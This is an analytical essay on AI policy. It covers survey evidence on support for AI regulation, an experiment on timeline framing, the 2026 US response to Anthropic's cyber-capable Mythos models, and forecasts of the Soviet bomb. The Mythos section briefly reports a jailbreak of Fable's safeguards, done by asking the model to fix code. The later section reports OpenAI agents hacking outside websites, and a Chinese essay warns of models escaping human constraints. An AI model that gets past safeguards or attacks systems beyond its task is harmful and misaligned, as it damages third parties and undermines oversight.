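| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

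Support for a ban rose from 21% to 63% when the alternative changed from mandatory standards to no regulation. A campaigner could therefore use this survey to argue either that voters want a ban or that they reject one. The proposed ban would have lasted only until research proved stronger systems safe. The wording of the options also contributed to the 78% figure. The option of mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the option of no regulation left users responsible for any illegal activity. The choice between required and voluntary review is a fairer test of support for binding rules. Voters still preferred required review by nearly three to one, although only half of those under 35 chose it.

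Questions that ask people to agree with a statement tend to produce even higher numbers. In the same survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Such figures may overstate support, because some people probably agree with whatever statement they see. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to AI and other minds, 71% said they supported government regulation to slow AI development, but 37% said they opposed it when asked about opposition instead, for a total of 108%.

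University surveys that aren't tied to a campaign also find demand for more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, which seems to describe the same survey, reports that even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. People evidently don't need to fear AI, or believe that superintelligence is near, to support regulation.

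### Expecting AI soon and wanting it regulated

Many Americans already have short timelines. Almost four years before ChatGPT, the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019) reported that the US public gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median respondent expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five. The institute did not define either term, so respondents may have had very different systems in mind. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

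Other surveys find much less confidence. Of about a thousand Swedes surveyed for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), only 28% expected AGI. Those who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to give later dates for an uncontrollable superintelligence. Anthropic's October 2026 survey found that the American public expected slower progress than the company's staff did.

The Sentience Institute argued that if people expect such systems within five years, policymakers should expect greater support for AI laws. This is plausible, but the institute inferred it from a survey in which short timelines and support for restrictions were both common, without showing that the same people held both views. Some of the support may come from a wider dislike of the technology. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in the same survey, 72% wanted to ban robot-human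 hybrids, compared with 63% for AGI smarter than humans.

Lundgren and Tallberg come closer to testing the link between forecasts and support for regulation. They found that the preference for safety over innovation was strongest among people who thought that AI was risky, that its effects were unpredictable, and that it would affect them personally. A person who expects transformative AI in 2030 is more likely to think it will affect them than one who expects it in 2070. But their analysis concerned perceptions of risk, not when people expected transformative AI, and someone who expects it soon may be looking forward to it.

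Even a strong correlation between short timelines and support for regulation would not show that one causes the other. People who already distrust AI companies may be more willing to believe alarming forecasts, and people who follow the news may come both to expect transformative AI soon and to want new laws. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found another influence in a 2023 German survey, where support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the current rules were adequate.

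Officials may also come to want regulation without becoming more pessimistic about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected local officials in spring 2022 and a similar number a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose significantly between the two, and by the second survey a majority of Republicans favoured it. Officials' expectations of how AI would affect the country and their communities by 2050 showed no detectable change. The surveys sampled different officials, and much else happened that year, so the results don't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise in support.

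### The experiment with three dates

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological theory of how distance changes the way people think. Trope and Liberman argue in *Temporal Construal* that people picture distant future events in terms of a few abstract features, and nearer events in more concrete detail. To a nurse, automation in 2060 is an economic trend, while automation in two years might mean missing a mortgage payment. An early date should therefore make the risk feel more real, which might make people want the government to act.

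A shorter forecast may change how people feel about AI, but it is less certain, even in theory, to change which policies they support. A near date may also make a policy's details more concrete, including its cost. Someone who likes the idea of a universal basic income in 2060 might worry about taxes if the payments were due to start next year.

The experiment took place in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults. A control group received no forecast. The other three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to make it possible to replace people in many kinds of jobs, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The three forecasts differed only in the date they gave. Participants then estimated when automation would take their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated several policies, including a universal basic income,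 limits on automation and funding for retraining.

Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for those policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced, describes the findings differently. It states that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", but also that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job. The second statement fits the published abstract better. That result doesn't show that a distant date worries people more than a near one, because two groups can have nearly the same results even if only one group's is statistically significant.

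The sample size limits what a null result can rule out. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two such groups is about 5.6 percentage points either way. The margin would differ somewhat for answers on a scale. An early date could therefore have shifted support by two or three points without the experiment detecting it. A shift of that size might matter in a close vote, but it is far less than many campaigners hope for.

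The result also agrees with Zhang's earlier work. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which telling people about workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Research cited in *AI labor politics* found that support for the far right and economic nationalism has grown where companies have installed robots, with little sign of a revolt against the robots themselves.

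### Why the result may not carry over to safety rules

Menon and Zhang asked about policies for workers, and people may think differently about safety rules. Among the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed, 64% agreed that the government should regulate AI, while 58% opposed a universal basic income. Many Americans have had views on welfare and taxes for decades, and a paragraph about AI is unlikely to change those views. They have had much less time to form a view on whether a company should test a model before releasing it. Of the policies Menon and Zhang asked about, limits on automation were the closest to a safety rule, but they are meant to protect jobs, and a law against models that help make weapons might not affect any jobs.

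Many participants may not have believed the early date. Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 might have seemed more credible than 2026, which was less than three years away. Participants who read a forecast expected automation only somewhat sooner than the control group did. This makes the null result hard to interpret, because if people rejected the date, their answers don't show what they would want if they accepted it. With US unemployment still low in 2026, any such doubts look reasonable.

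People may also respond differently now. In March 2024, AI agents could complete only short software tasks and had not yet broken into other companies' systems during tests. A claim that AI will match human experts within three years should sound more plausible to someone who has seen the models of 2026. But more voters have probably formed firm opinions since AI became an issue in the November midterm elections, and those opinions are harder to change.

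### Messages that did change opinions

Some information about AI affects what people want from government. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious political statement predicting that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. This raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%. A balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. An effect of 6.7 points would have had only about a two-in-three chance of reaching statistical significance with groups as small as Menon and Zhang's.

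The statements differed on whether AI would be good or bad for workers, not on how soon it would arrive. In a related experiment described by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and others (2025) showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The video increased support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This is further evidence that opinions on AI rules can change when opinions on welfare don't. It also suggests that watching a machine do part of one's job may be more persuasive than reading a forecast of when AI will arrive, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

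People who support intervention often don't act on it. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about three points less willing to sign.

Warnings of catastrophe can change beliefs about AI, but there is less evidence about their effect on policy views. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained higher than concern about catastrophe. One experiment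 also measured support for AI governance, but the article focuses on beliefs about risk.

Larger changes appeared in a less reliable study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The participants had chosen to attend, and there was no control group. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing that risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because almost everyone had agreed at the start. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most, and none of the self-described experts raised theirs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles on AI safety became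 only slightly more concerned, and the change was too small to be conclusive.

### How to test the effect on safety rules

A new experiment could use real forecasts that disagree. One group would read the AI Futures Project's forecast of when AI will be able to do all white-collar work, and a second would read the much later forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. A third would read the same description of the dangers with no date, because a warning might raise support regardless of the date. The researchers should leave out the forecasters' names at first, so that trust in a forecaster isn't mistaken for an effect of the date, and tell everyone about both forecasts at the end.

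The questions should describe specific binding rules and their drawbacks. Participants might choose between voluntary testing and a law that delays every new model by a month, and then consider a pause that could let Chinese companies catch up. A general question about regulation would leave little room for support to rise, since most people already say yes.

The researchers would also need to check whether participants believed the forecast they read. Suppose the early forecast persuades one reader in four to expect transformative AI before 2030, and raises support for mandatory testing by two percentage points overall. If the forecast affects support only by changing that belief, its average effect on the readers it persuaded is about eight points. If the survey didn't ask when participants expected transformative AI, the two-point increase would look like evidence that timelines hardly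 matter.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference on an evenly divided question, the study would need about 4,400 people in each group, or some 13,000 in all. That is not much larger than the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. The study should also let participants send a message to their representative, because so few people who say they will sign a petition actually do. The researchers could question the same people again in 2028. If the early forecast had failed by then, their answers would show whether the failure had made them less willing to believe the next forecast.

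## What moved governments in 2025 and 2026: forecasts or demonstrated capabilities

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and the government kept removing rules for AI companies. In April 2026 the company announced a model that could find and exploit flaws in software, and within ten weeks the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two products. American officials seem to have responded much more to what AI could already do than to forecasts, though public hostility to AI and a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon also mattered.

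Many of the statements that made headlines in these two years had no legal force, and companies sometimes complied with requests they were formally free to refuse.

| Date | What happened | Whom it legally bound |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI testing | Nobody; it ended a duty on AI companies |
| August 2025 | White House advisers dismissed the idea of imminent AGI | Nobody |
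| 20 March 2026 | The White House published a light-touch framework for Congress | Nobody |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signed an executive order on frontier models | Federal agencies, but not AI companies |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models | Anthropic, until 30 June |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Nobody |
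| August 2026 | Officials reportedly finished a testing framework and kept it secret | Nobody, officially |
| By 4 December 2026 | Members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier models | Nobody yet |

### A disappointing model reassures the White House

Biden's 2023 order had told AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that this discarded a plan for the Commerce Department to collect results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Trump had promised the revocation during his campaign, and no new evidence about AI prompted it. Vance's complaint in Paris about "hand-wringing" expressed the same outlook. In June 2025 the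 Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its testing centre, now CAISI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, many users found it disappointing. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* sets out his reasons: five American companies were competing closely and none had gained a monopoly, open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and AI models still needed people to set their goals and check their work. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, calling the notion of imminent AGI "now effectively proven wrong".

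Sacks's evidence did count against one forecast, in which a single company's AI improves so fast that no rival can catch up, though he added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". But several companies could still build dangerous models at about the same time, and GPT-5 was not a sign that progress had slowed. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that the model fell exactly on METR's trend for task time horizons, and that OpenAI had given a grand name to a refinement of earlier models. An official who had followed the measurements would have had no reason to relax, but the article warned that the launch would leave people like Sacks with "a false sense of security".

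Even then, in the autumn of 2025, Sens. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would have run the programme. But in December Trump signed an order intended to curb state AI laws, and the White House's framework of 20 March 2026 urged Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

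### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, 18 days after the framework appeared. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that attackers might have used it to endanger banks or hospitals. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected companies, including Apple, Google and several security firms, to repair their own software. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* reports that some unauthorised users gained access anyway.

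The government reacted within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, and on 17 April officials met Amodei. By early May the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. It was also considering a formal government review of new models, close to the Biden policy that its own officials had mocked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to theirs. "What changed? Mythos," Platformer concluded. (The column's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

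Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May giving the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release to others. He rejected it at the last moment after speaking to Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also led the effort to stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the plan.

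Less than two weeks later, senior aides persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, and he signed a revised order on 2 June. The main change cut the 90 days to 30, according to University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Some in the industry had wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found one other notable change, which was that agencies must also consult the Commerce Secretary. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, CyberScoop reported. He also said that officials meant the order to cover only a large step in cyber ability, such as Mythos, not every new version of an existing model (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*).

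The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is weaker than the argument over days suggests. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber ability and design a voluntary framework for government access to models. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before its public release. The order specifies that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

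Trump could hardly have imposed a binding requirement by executive order. As Just Security observed, he would have needed a new law or some existing legal power, and the order cited none. Companies could therefore legally ignore the period whether it was 30 days or 90. Silicon Valley still lobbied hard over its length, which suggests that companies expected the voluntary framework to be difficult to refuse.

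### The order against Anthropic

Ten days later, the government used another legal power, export-control law. On 9 June Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 for approved partners and Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, for general use (Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026)). On 12 June the company received a directive that Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, identified as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export.

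The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but the company understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

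Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the finding minor, but it also made an argument that does not depend on its honesty. It suspects that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. If so, a government that withdrew models over any narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases.

The government then retreated in stages, and the whole episode was over in less than three weeks. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the directive, and Fable 5 was back in public use the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

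By then OpenAI had changed its plans too. It introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a wider launch. Later that month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the latest models early, but a White House official told the same reporters that the White House gives no approvals for private companies' releases.

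Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together created a licensing regime, though none did so alone, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. Binding law applied for only 18 days of this period. Otherwise, the system depended on companies' expectation that the government might use its powers again.

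### Which cause explains which change

The model's cyber ability best explains the timing. In March the White House opposed any new regulator, and by May it was considering a formal review of new models. The June order also fits this explanation, because cyber ability alone determines which models it covers. A government worried mainly about forecasts of superintelligence would have had at least as much reason to test whether models could automate AI research. According to LawAI, Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities had moved her to support a federal bill.

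Officials still relied on a kind of forecast. When Bessent and Powell called in the bankers, nobody had used Mythos for a major attack, so the two were acting on what criminals or foreign governments might soon do with similar models. Chris McGuire, who had served on Biden's National Security Council, told GZERO Media that Mythos was "not a peak" and that Anthropic would have a model twice as powerful in four months. Chinese models are only months behind, so a forecast that rivals will copy an existing ability within a year is much easier to accept than one about a system nobody has built. A bank can also start repairing its software without deciding whether AGI is near.

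Some critics gave Anthropic's warnings a larger role. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, attributed the June directive to Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the company had invited far-reaching controls. The warnings probably did make officials quicker to see Mythos as a threat. But Anthropic had been issuing them for years and the administration had mostly dismissed them, so they can't explain why the policy changed in the spring of 2026.

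Public hostility grew more gradually. Voters blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and feared for their jobs, and many of Trump's supporters favoured regulation. That may have helped the aides who told him he could not delay for ever. But he still dropped the first order on 21 May, when a few calls from technology investors and executives influenced him more than public opinion did.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow "all lawful use" of its models. That dispute may have affected how harshly the government treated Anthropic in June, since it received an order and OpenAI received only a request. The difference could also be because Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, so officials could just ask OpenAI to wait. Revenge is unlikely to have been the whole motive, because the government restricted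 OpenAI too. Just Security also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concerns that led to the directive. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so he had little to gain from a vendetta against it.

These explanations also help account for the response to GPT-5. In both August 2025 and April 2026, officials judged the future by the latest product, which left them complacent the first time and alarmed the second. Demonstrations move governments faster than forecasts do, but a modest model is a poor guide to what comes next.

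### Incidents, an election and three bills

Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made the first federal proposal after Mythos. Their June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a stronger version, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill cut the time for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours, and that three of the four kinds of incident it covered involved no actual harm. The bill would also have created a public register of frontier developers.

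The July bill would have gone further than the Illinois audits. Independent, government-licensed organisations would have judged whether a company's safety framework was good enough, and auditors would have checked that the company followed it (Foundation for American Innovation). The Commerce Department could have intervened only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Forecasts had some influence on the sponsors. Rep. Scott Peters, a supporter, wanted Congress to act "before this technology outruns us" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). But this urgency did not lead to a law. In early September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board, and that the company had known for weeks. The Senate was still on its summer recess (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety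 concerns mount*).

When senators returned, several pressed for action. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel as we hurtle towards AGI". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, based his case on both what had happened and what might happen, citing developers' loss of control of rogue agents and progress far faster than he and others had assumed. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal had called on congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill. Senate negotiators had meanwhile drafted another bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). These efforts had little effect.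 Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Trump's tone shifted during the same months, though not steadily. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early October he set up a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*), and in early November he said he didn't mind guardrails. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The hacking incidents, the election and his new advisers could each have influenced him, and his statements don't establish which did.

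Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. Candidates in both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, none of which depends on when AGI arrives. According to a post-election analysis in Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but the AI industry's campaign groups did badly and those favouring safety rules did well. Legislators may remember how these groups fared, even if AI swayed few voters.

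*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills under discussion a month after the election: Schiff's MONITOR Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
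|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| What it would require of developers | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What else sets it apart | The least prescriptive of the three | In effect turns the administration's current practice into law | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

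Unlike the June draft, none of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Mythos can't explain the shift, because the June draft was already a response to Mythos. The rogue agents and the election came between the June draft and these three, and probably both contributed.

The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth depend more on a short forecast than its other provisions do, since there would be little reason to slow progress that was already slow. Yet most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's task time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. The Act's evaluators could at least watch models before release, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

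All three would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Meanwhile, his administration's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. No federal statute requires such audits, so it is unclear what penalty a company would face for missing the deadline.

### China's November statements

Chinese officials also spoke more urgently in November, though China had not had an episode like the one over Mythos. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment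 called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The essay combined observed behaviour with a forecast, much as Schiff had. Neither statement is law. China's 2023 rules on chatbots do bind companies, but they mainly concern political content. Public statements were a poor guide to what the Chinese or US government would do. An article in *Qiushi* can signal where policy is heading and lets Chinese officials discuss the subject, but the Party has published many warnings that never became rules. The United States used legal force against a frontier model in June, although its president was still dismissing the danger in September.

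### Whether late action produced worse rules

Several people who disagree about regulation in general thought the government had handled the June episode badly. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said that because officials had earlier dismissed AI risks, they had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts they needed, which led to an "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS). Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the directive "baffling", since the same administration was loosening controls on selling chips to China. Some in the industry even longed for Biden's rules, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

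The directive also hurt allies. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the directive took it away within days. Foreign organisations that had been using the model to find security flaws in their own systems lost access too. Chatham House argued that cutting off allied testing institutes also weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis, and that controls immediately before release do not slow the development of stronger models.

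There is also a reasonable case for waiting until capabilities are demonstrated. As Amodei has argued, legislators in 2023 did not know which dangers to write rules for. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have selected models by computing power, whereas the June order uses a test of the dangerous ability itself. The government acted 66 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, far faster than any legislature. It also withdrew a mistaken or excessive order in under three weeks, while a badly designed statute could have lasted for years. Even the Center for American Progress, which fears abuse of the new powers, accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

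Keeping Biden's order would not have prevented the trouble in June. The order gave the government information, and by Anthropic's account the government already had plenty, since officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. But they had no agreed standard for deciding whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify a recall. A testing law passed in 2024 or 2025 might have included one, though it might have been too strict or too lax.

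The worst features of the episode were procedural, and Congress could have prevented them years earlier, without evidence about Mythos, by deciding who may block a model, what reasons they must give, how long a block may last and how a company can appeal. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the June order set up the right structure and failed only by leaving it voluntary. But making it mandatory without those procedural rules would have given more power to an administration that was already fighting Anthropic in court. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Export-control decisions are largely exempt from ordinary judicial review, but under a statute with a right of appeal, the company could have asked a judge to examine the jailbreak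 report the following week, and the government would have had to show that the danger was real.

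## Two past disputes over how soon a weapon would arrive

In 2026 American officials mostly waited to see what an AI model could do before restricting it. Their predecessors twice had to choose a policy before an adversary had the weapon they feared, and both times much of the argument was about how soon it would arrive. Between 1945 and 1949 they disagreed about how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. Many people who expected a Soviet bomb soon wanted an international agreement to control atomic energy, but they never got one. In the late 1990s officials disagreed about how soon North Korea, Iran or Iraq could hit the United States with a long-range missile. Many who expected the missiles soon wanted the United States to leave an arms control treaty, which it did in 2002.

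### How long until a Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the American atomic bomb, gave three different estimates within three months of how long another country would need to build one. According to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves told the War Department in September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need up to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how little it cared about secrecy. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and more likely 20.

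Several physicists expected the bomb much sooner. Time's *World War III Preview* reported that Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz thought almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The table compares that date with estimates Gordin collected and with the CIA estimates in Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

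| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | About two years too late |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | Nearly two years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | Five years | About two years too late |
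| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | A few months to four years too late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest | About four years too late |

The CIA's estimates became more precise but less accurate as its analysts kept working on them. The analysts repeated the 1953 date in a report dated 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

In June 1947 the analysts had also worked out the earliest possible date. They assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, and would move as fast as the Manhattan Project from then on. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test, so the analysts put the earliest Soviet bomb at January 1950. The assumed pace was almost exactly right, since the Soviets tested a bomb 32 months after starting their reactor. But they had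 started it in December 1946, half a year before the analysts' starting point.

### Why secret knowledge made the forecasts worse

Gordin found that people with more access to secret information generally gave later dates, and that the earlier dates were closer to the truth. Unlike most physicists, Groves knew that the United States and its allies had quietly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and thought a country ruined by war could not build a whole nuclear industry. The physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as capable as the scientists who built the American bomb.

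Groves correctly predicted that shortages of uranium and heavy industry would slow the Soviets more than the physics would. He failed to allow for Joseph Stalin, who could force the economy to serve the project however much civilians suffered, and take factories from occupied Europe. He also seems to have ignored Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, though he knew more about it than almost anyone. Uranium turned out to be fairly common. It had seemed scarce because hardly anybody had had a reason to look for it before the war.

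The CIA's analysts believed that the Soviet Union was short of uranium even when they had evidence against it. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts noted this but believed pre-war geological surveys, which implied that the Soviets did not have that much ore.

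Secrecy also kept people from correcting one another. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science policy, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how secrecy rules stopped Bush, Conant and Szilard from challenging Groves effectively. Groves could reply that his critics had not seen what he had seen.

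The armed services had their own reasons for preferring one date to another. The new Air Force, which would deliver America's atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon. The Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it later. Both had data to support their view, and neither was necessarily lying, but a service's forecast was weak evidence unless somebody without the same interest agreed with it.

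Many forecasters who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Repeating the same forecast can be consistent. Someone who thinks an event has a constant 13% chance of happening each year will put the median five years away, however long they have waited. But a constant chance makes sense only for something that could happen at any time, such as an earthquake. The Soviets were working through a series of steps, so each year of work should have brought the date closer.

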